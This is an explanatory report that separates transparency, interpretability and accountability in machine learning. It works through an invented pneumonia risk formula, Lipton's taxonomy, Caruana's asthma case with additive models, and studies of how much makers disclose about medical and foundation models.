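# Transparency, interpretability and accountability: three levels of understanding a machine-learning model

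## The three levels and the model they are about

Transparency, interpretability and accountability are three levels of understanding a machine-learning model. A model is transparent when information about how it was made and how it works is open to inspection. It is interpretable to a person who can understand, in terms they already use, what it has learned and why it gives an output. An identified person or body is accountable for the model when they understand enough to justify its use to those entitled to ask, and can face consequences. The distinctions matter most when a model's output affects someone's health or money, as when a hospital sorts patients by risk or a bank scores loan applicants.

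Authors in computer science, law and medicine define transparency, interpretability and accountability differently, and often use the words interchangeably. A worked example helps to distinguish them.

### A small model and a large one

A hospital might want to know which of its pneumonia patients are most likely to die. It has the records of several thousand past patients, each with a few facts noted at admission and the outcome. A programmer could ask the doctors for rules and write them down. In machine learning, the programmer chooses only the general form of the rule, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it until the predicted risks fit what happened to the past patients. The PHG Foundation's health care report *black box interpretable machine learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, saying that people train such systems and do not explicitly program them.

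A learned model is a rule for turning inputs, called features, into outputs. A patient's age, for example, can be a feature. Training uses data to set the numbers in the rule, called parameters, so no person chooses them.

The hospital's model is invented, and its numbers are round. It has four features, all of them yes-or-no facts, and five parameters:

log-odds of death = −4 + 1.0 (if over 65) + 1.2 (if blood pressure is low) + 0.8 (if breathing is fast) − 0.5 (if the patient has asthma)

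Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Models of this type, called logistic regressions, add up contributions in log-odds so that the risk always stays between 0% and 100%. The formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns the total back into a risk.

Two hypothetical patients are both over 65, with low blood pressure and a normal breathing rate, and differ only in that one has asthma.

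| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Over 65 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Low blood pressure | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Fast breathing (absent) | 0 | 0 |
| Asthma | −0.5 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Risk of death | about 9% | about 14% |

Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds multiplies every patient's odds by about 0.61, but the effect on the risk itself varies. Here it is about five percentage points; for a patient with none of the other three signs, asthma lowers the risk only from 1.8% to 1.1%. Four yes-or-no features allow only sixteen kinds of patient, so a doctor could calculate and list every risk the model can output, from 1.1% to 27%.

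A neural network with a million parameters can do the same job. Its features are the same four facts and a couple of hundred other entries from the admission record. (With the four facts alone, sixteen rows would describe its behaviour completely too, however many parameters it had.) The network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own parameters, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. No single parameter gives the effect of asthma. The asthma entry feeds into many units, and its effect on the predicted risk depends on the other entries, so asthma may lower the predicted risk for one patient and raise it for another. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, call the internal parameters of neural networks "virtually incomprehensible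 for humans".

Such a network is the standard example of a black box, a model whose workings are either hidden from the person dealing with it or too complex for them to understand. If a company sold the five-parameter formula but kept it secret, the formula would be a black box to every doctor who used it, and publishing it would solve the problem. Publishing the network would help much less, because it would still be too complex to understand. *Is accuracy enough?* (2026), a paper on decision support in clinical neurophysiology, likewise counts both inaccessible and impenetrably complex algorithms as black boxes. What makes a model opaque also depends on the person. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes developers who cannot follow the computation, domain experts who do not know what scientific idea, if any, lies behind it, and ordinary users who have no common-sense grasp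 of it.

### Three questions to put to the model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton words the question of transparency as "How does the model work?" For the small model, the formula and the conversion to a risk answer most of this question, and anyone with a calculator can check the 9%. But the formula does not show which hospital's records went into training, what reading counted as low blood pressure, or how well the model did on patients outside the training data. In *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) also ask for this kind of information: how developers built the model, which variables it includes and why, and in what contexts they trained, tested and deployed it.

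The hospital could disclose just as much about the network by publishing the code, a description of the records and all million parameters, but its doctors would learn almost nothing about why a patient scored 9%. Beaudouin and colleagues accept this. On their account, transparency can simply mean that the information is available as it stands, and someone may still have to make it intelligible.

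Interpretability means understanding what the model has learned and why it gave a particular output. For the small model, a doctor can explain both in clinical terms. In the model, age over 65, fast breathing and, most of all, low blood pressure are associated with a higher risk of death, and asthma with a lower one. This patient's predicted risk is well above the minimum because of age and blood pressure, though asthma lowers it somewhat.

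The last part of that answer should make the doctor pause, because asthma is a lung disease, yet the model treats it as lowering the risk of death from a lung infection. Researchers have found the same oddity in a real pneumonia model. The formula shows how much the asthma term counts for, but not why it is negative. Tomova and colleagues would therefore not yet call the model interpretable, since they reserve the word for cases where people also know the context, the meaning of the variables and the relations among them. The working definition is a little looser, but even under it, a doctor who knows that the asthma term is minus 0.5 but not what in the records produced it understands only part of what the model learned.

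The words "a given person" matter in that definition. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how methods generate explanations, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and adds that what is meaningful depends on the person's task and background knowledge. A statistician can read log-odds easily, but the patient would probably prefer to hear that about 9 in 100 people with the same signs die.

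The doctor cannot give such an account for the network. A separate method might produce one after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Whether it helped would depend partly on the doctor and partly on the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matched what the network computes.

Neither the five numbers nor the million can be used to work out who is answerable for the model. Suppose the hospital sends the patient home because of the 9%, the patient dies, and the family asks why. Accountability requires someone, perhaps the head of the emergency department or the hospital's board, who can tell them why the hospital relied on the model and what it knew about the asthma term, and who stands to lose something if the reasons are bad. The invented hospital has not yet named anyone, so nobody is accountable for its small model, even though the model is open and largely readable.

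### Where the three levels come from

The order of the levels follows *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022), by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, who work mainly in law and computer science. They reviewed declarations and policy statements that mostly use such terms as aspirations, and tried to establish what each term requires in practice. They sorted the concepts by when each arises in the life of a system, and by whether the system's operators volunteer the information ("push") or people who want to understand or challenge the system have to seek it out ("pull").

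They start with transparency, which means that operators make information about an automated system readily available from the outset, including the system's existence, how it operates, its code and its use of data. Interpretability, which they treat together with "intelligibility", builds on transparency and is the ability to understand that information. They give it a lay sense, understanding at the level of ordinary human reasoning, and a technical sense, understanding how a model's logic relates to its results. In the technical sense, they consider three kinds of model the most interpretable: linear models, models in which a feature always moves the result in the same direction, and models with few features and simple interactions. The pneumonia formula fits all three descriptions, provided its linearity is measured in log-odds rather than risk.

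Accountability comes last. Williams and colleagues say its core is answerability, an obligation to give information about an action, to explain or justify it, and to accept some consequence. They break this down into questions such as who owes the account and to whom. They also argue that accountability makes the earlier steps effective. If nobody can hold a hospital to account for failing to be transparent, a principle of transparency is unlikely to change what the hospital does.

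They place explainability between interpretability and accountability. At this step, the operator selects from the available and understandable information and gives an account of the system's use to a particular audience. The three levels leave this step out because an explanation is something one person gives another, not a state of understanding, and it can fail. Zhong uses two terms from knowledge management to make this point, "sense-giving" for conveying meaning to others and "sense-reading" for interpreting what one receives, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. For example, a leaflet informing the patient that their log-odds are −2.3 is a kind of explanation, but most patients would not understand it. A statistician, however, can understand the five-parameter formula without anyone explaining it. Explanation therefore counts here as a means to interpretability,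 often a necessary one, and as something an accountable person must be able to give.

Counting a post-hoc explanation as a route to interpretability makes it easier to mistake a persuasive picture for insight into the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) guards against this familiar mistake by keeping "interpretability" for models that a pathologist can understand directly, from their structure or ordinary outputs, with no added explanation. It uses "explainability" for evidence that accompanies an output, and recommends evaluating that evidence as an artefact, without assuming that it reveals the model's true reasoning. If post-hoc explanations may also count as a route to interpretability, the test of faithfulness has to guard against the mistake instead.

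No single text seems to have proposed exactly transparency, interpretability and accountability as three levels of human understanding, so these levels draw on several authors. The closest schemes relate the terms differently. Beaudouin and colleagues put accountability at the top but count interpretability as part of transparency. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (2025), on medical imaging, treats transparency, interpretability and explainability as pillars of accountability.

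### How loosely authors use the words

Emergency medicine is a good example of how these terms are ordinarily used. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, reviewed 33 papers and found that 29 of them raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability. The reviewers note that technical papers distinguish these terms. The emergency-care papers did not clearly do so, and used all of them for one concern, whether practitioners and patients can understand well enough how decisions are made. The 29 papers all raised the theme but did not necessarily confuse the terms, so the figure does not measure how common the confusion is. Accountability remained more distinct, and Lim and colleagues could list moral and legal accountability as separate themes, each in 13 papers.

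Specialists disagree as well. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 people from industry and universities who work on language-processing systems to define "explainability" and "interpretability". Seven said the two words are interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs and decisions, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, which covers much of what this report calls transparency. Fifteen people are too few to represent the field, and the interviewers warn against generalising from their percentages. However, all the participants had at least two years' experience, and usage varied more among the academics than among the practitioners.

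Whether the pneumonia network counts as transparent depends on which published definition is used. Innani and colleagues ask whether developers have disclosed enough for others to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern a system. With its code, parameters, training records and known failures fully documented, the network could meet that standard. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a survey of more than 50 earlier surveys, calls a model transparent only if a human can understand the mechanism of its behaviour. The same network fails that test. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* (2026) uses the word even more broadly, as a term meant to capture accountability, safety and informed consent.

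Tomova and colleagues call the conflation of transparency, explainability and interpretability a serious problem and set out to end it. But their own definition of interpretability ends with a sentence about "explainability", apparently by mistake.

Accountability also has several meanings. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, found that people in health care understand and handle it differently depending on their expertise and field of work. The definition furthest from answerability is in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026), which defines accountability as the degree to which every decision of a model is traceable to a specific model version. Under that definition, the hospital could make its pneumonia model accountable by recording a version number with each risk score, even if nobody there could tell the family why the hospital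 had trusted the 9%.

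## Transparency: seeing how a model is built and works

People who ask for a transparent model may want its makers to disclose where the training data came from, what the code and parameters are, how the model did in tests and what it is for. They may instead want a mechanism that a person can follow from input to output. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026), an article on diabetes care, similarly distinguishes how a tool makes decisions from how people govern it through their choice of data and algorithm and their audits. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (2026) includes both when it defines transparency as the openness with which developers document and communicate a system's design, data sources and decision-making.

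Disclosure and a mechanism that people can follow do not always occur together. A hospital could print the pneumonia formula on a card, so that doctors can follow it, while disclosing very little about the records behind it. The million-parameter network, if published in full, would be disclosed but still too complex to follow. Disclosure is enough to meet the working definition of transparency, which requires only that the information be open to inspection. Requiring a mechanism that someone can follow is stricter.

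### What it takes to follow a mechanism

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton distinguishes transparency at three levels: the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) and the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency).

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. The pneumonia formula requires at most four additions and a conversion into a risk, which takes about a minute with a calculator.

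A decision tree is a learned model in the form of branching yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question, until the patient arrives at an end point, called a leaf, which holds the predicted risk. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions that any patient has to answer. A tree of depth 4 has up to 2⁴ = 16 leaves, so it could hold exactly the hospital's sixteen risks, one for each kind of patient. A tree of depth 20 has up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. At fifty leaves to a page it would fill about 21,000 pages, and nobody could take it in. Yet a doctor could still get one patient through it in a few minutes, because no patient answers more than twenty questions. (A few thousand patient records could not produce a tree this large, since every leaf needs at least one past patient.)

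Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. The deep tree is simulatable only in the second sense.

A linear model with 5,000 features is the same type of model as the pneumonia formula, but at ten seconds a term, one prediction would take the doctor almost fourteen hours. If the features are yes-or-no diagnoses and a typical patient has only thirty of them, the doctor can skip the rest, but the list of 5,000 weights is still too long to keep in mind. The network needs roughly a million multiplications for each prediction, which would take nearly four months of nonstop work at the same pace.

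Lipton concedes that what counts as reasonable time is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable just because of its type, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a large enough example of any of them. If the hospital trained a network on its four yes-or-no facts, with two units in the middle and one at the end, the network would have thirteen parameters, including a constant for each unit. A patient person could work through it in minutes.

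Decomposability requires every input, parameter and step of the calculation to have a plain meaning. The pneumonia formula meets this requirement, since the 1.0 for age is the rise in log-odds that goes with being over 65. Trees of either depth also meet it, because each question can be put into words; Lipton's example is a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Whether the linear model with 5,000 features is decomposable depends on the features. Named diagnoses have a plain meaning, but a blood result divided by its own average over the past week and multiplied by another blood result does not. Linear models often need such hand-made features to match the performance of neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. The network may therefore have the more meaningful inputs, as Lipton points out, but its parameters have no plain meaning.

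Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead, because it depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% among old people and from 4% to 2% among young people. Of 1,000 vaccinated people, 900 are old, and 92 of the 1,000 catch flu. Of 1,000 unvaccinated people, only 100 are old, and 56 of the 1,000 catch it. A model without age as a feature would give vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding age would make the weight negative. The weight of minus 0.5 for asthma might also change, or even become positive, if the hospital added a fifth feature.

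A model has algorithmic transparency if people can prove how its training procedure will behave, even on data they have not yet seen. Training a logistic regression means searching for the parameters with the smallest error on past patients. The error, plotted against the parameters, is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so any sound search ends at the same five numbers. This holds as long as no feature merely repeats the others and no combination of features perfectly separates deaths from survivals. With 5,000 features and only 4,000 patients, it is no longer guaranteed, because many sets of weights can fit the records equally well. Programmers usually restore a single answer by adding a penalty for large weights.

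The usual way to build a tree is to pick the question that best separates the patients who died from those who survived, then do the same within each resulting group. Every step is easy to understand, but the result may not be the best possible tree, and a few changed records can alter an early question and everything below it. Training a neural network starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same records usually end with different parameters. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how these training procedures work or could guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem, and there is no such guarantee for the thirteen-parameter network either.

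| Model | One prediction by hand | Small enough to take in whole | Plain meaning of the parts | Training understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree of depth 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each step, but no guarantee of the best tree |
| Tree of depth 20 | Yes | No | Yes | Each step, but no guarantee of the best tree |
| Linear model, 5,000 features | Only if most features are absent | No | Depends on the features | Yes, given enough data or a penalty |
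| Network, 13 parameters | Yes | Yes | Inputs only | No |
| Network, a million parameters | No | No | Inputs only | No |

A hospital that knows only that a model is a tree or a network therefore knows little about whether its doctors can follow the model. Human doctors would be less transparent than most of these models, since, as Lipton remarks, people have none of the three forms of transparency.

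Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee understanding. A clerk with a calculator can work out the 9% from the patient's record without knowing what log-odds are or noticing anything odd about the asthma term. Experiments have given mixed results on whether being able to follow a model helps people notice its mistakes.

### Why a model can be opaque

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, identified three sources of opacity. Companies and states deliberately keep some models secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read code or a formula. And some models work on a scale, and in a way, that does not fit human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot follow them.

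Disclosure removes only the secrecy around a model. It does not give people the technical skill to understand the information, though a patient group or a journalist can then find an expert to read it. A complex model also remains just as complex after disclosure.

If a company sells the pneumonia formula as a trade secret, the main obstacle for a statistician is secrecy, which may be easy to get around. Anyone who can enter invented patients into the software can recover the formula with just five. A patient with none of the four features gets a risk of 1.8%, or log-odds of −4. A patient whose only feature is being over 65 gets 4.7%, or log-odds of −3, so age adds 1.0 to the log-odds. Three more patients, each with one of the other features, give the remaining numbers. The method works if the software shows enough decimal places and the outsider has guessed that the model is a logistic regression.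 Without that guess, sixteen invented patients, one for each combination of features, would still reveal everything the model can output.

A real patient, who receives one score and cannot try out others, learns almost nothing about the weights. Loan applicants are often in a similar position. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Borrowers benefit from that choice only as far as FICO shares the model's terms. One argument for withholding some terms is that borrowers could game them. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more, and that this may make the score a worse predictor.

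When a network's weights (parameters) are public, the main obstacle to transparency is complexity, though some secrecy can remain. Publishing the weights lets people inspect how the network works, but not how its developers made it. For example, the weights do not come with a list of the records used to train the network.

### What makers disclose

Documentation can supply information about a model that its weights don't contain. The best-known format is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and sets out its intended use, limits and test results under various conditions. *AID-RT* (2026), which proposes a model card for radiotherapy, lists similar formats, including datasheets, which describe how and why people collected a dataset, and IBM's factsheets, which describe how a model was made and put to use. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation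 of AI* (2026), a qualitative study from a European network, compares such documents to the leaflet in a packet of medicine and suggests making them mandatory, but notes that model cards are not yet widely used. In the United States, however, a rule proposed in December 2025 would drop a model-card requirement for certified health software, according to *The VIBE-HI framework* (2026).

For medical devices, much of the evidence on disclosure comes from the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises a product. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of all 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024. Only 49 (29.2%) gave both sensitivity (the share of ill people whom the device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy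 people whom it clears). Sex appeared in 43.5% of summaries. Race or ethnicity appeared in only 15.5%, up from the 3.6% that an earlier review found for devices authorised from 1995 to 2023.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices and found that more than half had no published figure for the size of the training sample. This count covers only public information, and the regulator may have seen more. Information can also be missing because nobody did the study that would have produced it, and more openness would not fill that gap. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives the main finding of a census of devices authorised up to December 2025.

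Makers seem more willing to describe a product's inputs and outputs than how they built it. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) assessed the documentation of 14 medical AI products using the same questions. The documentation specified the inputs and outputs for all 14 products, but gave the locations of the training data for only five and the period in which it was collected for only three.

Transparency is harder to achieve with generative models. *Generative AI in Medicine* (Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a doctor's note to explain how they differ from predictive models. A predictive model might estimate from the note whether the patient has cancer, while a generative model learns what such notes look like and can write new ones. Large language models, the dominant kind for text, learn by predicting the next word. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical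 Applications, Part II* (2026), vendors of commercial models do not disclose the exact weights or the composition of the training data, and sometimes do not give a precise version number. It advises researchers to record the dates of use and keep transcripts, because they may be unable to query the same model later. Vendors of veterinary AI also disclose little. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (2026) scored the public information on commercial veterinary products, weighting it by clinical risk. Imaging tools averaged 13.1%, while generative and "ambient" tools averaged 1.8%, with a median of zero.

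The broadest measurement, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies that make general-purpose generative models on 100 indicators, each worth one point for a specific disclosure. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed the least about how they made their models. Of the 34 points for matters such as data, computing power and cost, the median company earned six, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

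Releasing the weights earns only one of the 100 points, so a company can release them and still score badly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote all but nine of the indicators, made several of them stricter and scored a different group of companies. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 scores describe flagship models as of May that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which have since had successors. Even a score of 95 measures only disclosure, because none of the hundred indicators concerns whether a person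 can follow the model's computation.

### Whether seeing is enough

Even full disclosure might not give people the understanding or control they want. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Several concern how much people can learn by looking at a system, because too much information can hide what matters and the system can change after people have inspected it. Others concern governing the system, since disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it.

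The hospital's doctors couldn't get past the first step with the network, and the second step can fail even with the small model. The patient's family could fully understand the five-parameter formula and still have no way to make the hospital stop using it. Ananny and Crawford also object to looking only inside the model, because a system includes the people and institutions around it. Whether a patient with a 9% risk is sent home depends on the threshold the hospital chose, how many beds were free and how much the doctor on duty relied on the score, none of which the formula includes.

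Disclosure lets outsiders check a model without understanding it. If the network's weights are public, a second hospital can run it on its own past patients. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of about 9%, about 90 should have died. If 150 did, the network understates these patients' risk. The hospital can repeat the count for women, people over 80 or patients with asthma, or change one entry in a record and see how the predicted risk changes.

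Sometimes a single disclosed fact about a model is enough to suggest a fault. Almarie and colleagues recall a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used health care spending as a stand-in for medical need. Anyone who knows that a model predicts spending can suspect this fault and test for it by comparing the scores with patients' actual health.

However, outsiders need more than a model's weights to check it. A good test result means little if the test cases were also in the training data, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much the two overlapped. They also found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that only some let third parties assess a model before release.

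So the reply rebuts the claim that disclosure is useless to people who cannot follow the model, but it does not answer Ananny and Crawford's point about power. A patient who learns of the network's fault may have nobody to complain to, even though the second hospital can stop using the network. Checks against past records cannot catch every error either. If asthma patients at the second hospital also died less often than others, the network would pass the check, but the doctors would still not know why asthma went with a lower risk, or whether it was safe to send the next asthma patient home.

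## Interpretability: grasping what a model has learned

A doctor can know every number in the pneumonia formula and still not know why asthma lowers the predicted risk. The formula is enough for checking a colleague's arithmetic, but to decide whether a patient with asthma can safely go home, the doctor also has to know what the asthma term reflects. Interpretability therefore depends on the person and the purpose as well as the model, so calling a model "interpretable" assumes a particular person and purpose even when neither is named.

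### Three definitions and their tests

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or show a machine-learning system to people in terms they understand. It proposes using experiments to establish what is understandable. The most demanding experiments give the model to the people who will use it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and test whether it helps them do their job better, for instance by catching more errors. Less demanding ones give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or saying what would have to change to get a different output. The least demanding involve no people and score the model on a stand-in for understanding, such as how few features it uses. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have linked the stand-in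 to what people understand.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez distinguishes understanding from possessing information. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming, but does not understand why unless they can answer what-if questions, such as what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adds that understanding comes in degrees, depending on how well a person grasps the connections between a model's parts, and that people demonstrate it by using what they know, for example to repair a system or to game it.

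Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put their definition as an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

Sokol and Flach use "explainability" to mean something close to interpretability as defined here. In their account, people come to understand a model by reasoning about what they can see of it, using what they already know about machine learning and the subject. An algorithm can do some of this reasoning for them. Sokol and Flach would test people's understanding by questioning them, much as teachers do. The questions should go beyond what the explanation covered, because people can recite an answer without being able to apply it.

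The clerk who works out the 9% with a calculator would pass the simplified tasks, because the clerk can predict the output and find by trial that normal blood pressure would lower the risk to about 3%. But the clerk could not say whether patients with asthma would still do better than others if the hospital stopped admitting them. Páez would call this a low degree of understanding, and Sokol and Flach would attribute it to missing background knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim would probably agree if they tested the clerk on the real task of finding patients who are unsafe to send home. The definitions conflict less than their wording suggests, and whether someone counts as understanding the model depends largely on which questions they have to answer.

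### A model made of curves

The real pneumonia model with the odd asthma term comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They wanted a model that doctors could read but that was as accurate as the best black boxes, and chose a generalised additive model, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is the risk. The link function g converts the risk into log-odds. β₀ is the starting value, and each fⱼ gives the amount that one feature, xⱼ, adds to the total. The hospital's five-parameter formula is a simple case in which every feature is yes-or-no. For a feature such as age in years, fⱼ can be a curve. In the real model, age contributes about −0.27 to the log-odds up to age 50, nothing at around 70 and +0.35 at 86, so going from 50 to 86 multiplies the odds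 of death by about 1.9.

Each term depends on only one feature, so people can plot it with the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. The curve is the same for every patient, whatever else is in the record. A doctor could work out the model's prediction by reading one height off each plot, adding the heights to the starting value and converting the total into a risk. The plots therefore describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out.

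Separate curves cannot show how one feature's effect depends on another. Caruana and colleagues therefore added a few pairwise terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and drew each as a heat map, with a feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The training procedure fitted the single-feature curves first, ranked all 1,035 pairs by how well they accounted for the remaining errors, and kept ten.

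The model stays readable because the pairs are few. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that if terms could combine any number of features, every function would fit the additive form. That would include the million-parameter network. Even a single curve can be hard to read. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that many works tacitly assume people can understand any function of one variable by plotting it, which is sometimes too optimistic. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) found that doctors could read such plots correctly and confidently, but that this depended on how complex the functions were.

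### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several types of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A rule-learning system was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

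The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had kept their death rate low.

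The researchers were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers judged the networks too dangerous for real patients and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing the asthma weight.

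Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained their model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients of another hospital would be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many simple models, typically decision trees, into one that is hard to interpret.

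| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The gaps on the pneumonia data are small, and some may be due to chance. But the readability of the additive models clearly did not come with a large loss of accuracy. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, and by much more, 0.86 to 0.77, on another pneumonia dataset.

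The new model also learned the asthma pattern. The plot has only two heights, one for patients with asthma and a higher one for patients without. Anyone can see this, so the sign of the term is transparent, but the reason for it is not in the model. The 46 features cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment patients went on to receive, so nobody could have discovered the role of intensive care by studying the plots. To a reader without medical knowledge, the asthma plot looks no more suspicious than the one for cancer, where the risk goes up. A doctor would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous, and knows or can find out where hospitals send such patients.

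Repairing the model also takes medical knowledge. Deleting the asthma term is easy and does not bias the predictions as a whole, because Caruana and colleagues shift every curve to average zero across the training patients. But deletion treats asthma as irrelevant. An expert could instead redraw the plot so that asthma raises the risk, though it is hard to tell from the records by how much, since most of the patients with asthma had received intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets experts make such edits on screen and see their effects.

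A hospital that wanted to forecast how many patients would die under its usual care would be right to keep the term. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when they have not fully specified what they want from a system, for example because it optimises a stand-in for the real goal. The pneumonia models predicted who would die after the usual treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know who needed that treatment.

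Other plots looked odd. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. They were able to explain a strange curve for heart rate. The records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because staff had apparently treated these as normal and entered them as zero.

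A medical explanation that fits a plot may still be wrong. The curve for age jumps at 67, perhaps because people retire and change their insurance, or because of another feature related to age. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how easily related features can lead to wrong explanations. They generated data in which three features directly affected the outcome, and trained an additive model on those three. They then replaced one with a closely related feature that had no direct effect. The typical error barely changed, from 0.528 to 0.539, but the plots now attributed the effect to the wrong feature. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models of similar accuracy, because a single set of plots can look like the only possible interpretation of the data.

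### From transparency to comprehension

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehension. Their case for its being insufficient runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is comprehensible only to someone, and people differ in what they can comprehend.
2. Transparency lets people see a model's features, parameters and steps.
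3. To understand the model, they or an algorithm must still pick out what is relevant and reason about it.
4. This reasoning requires knowledge of how such models work and of the subject.
5. Some people lack the knowledge, and some transparent models are too large for anyone to reason about unaided.
6. A model can therefore be transparent to people who do not comprehend it.

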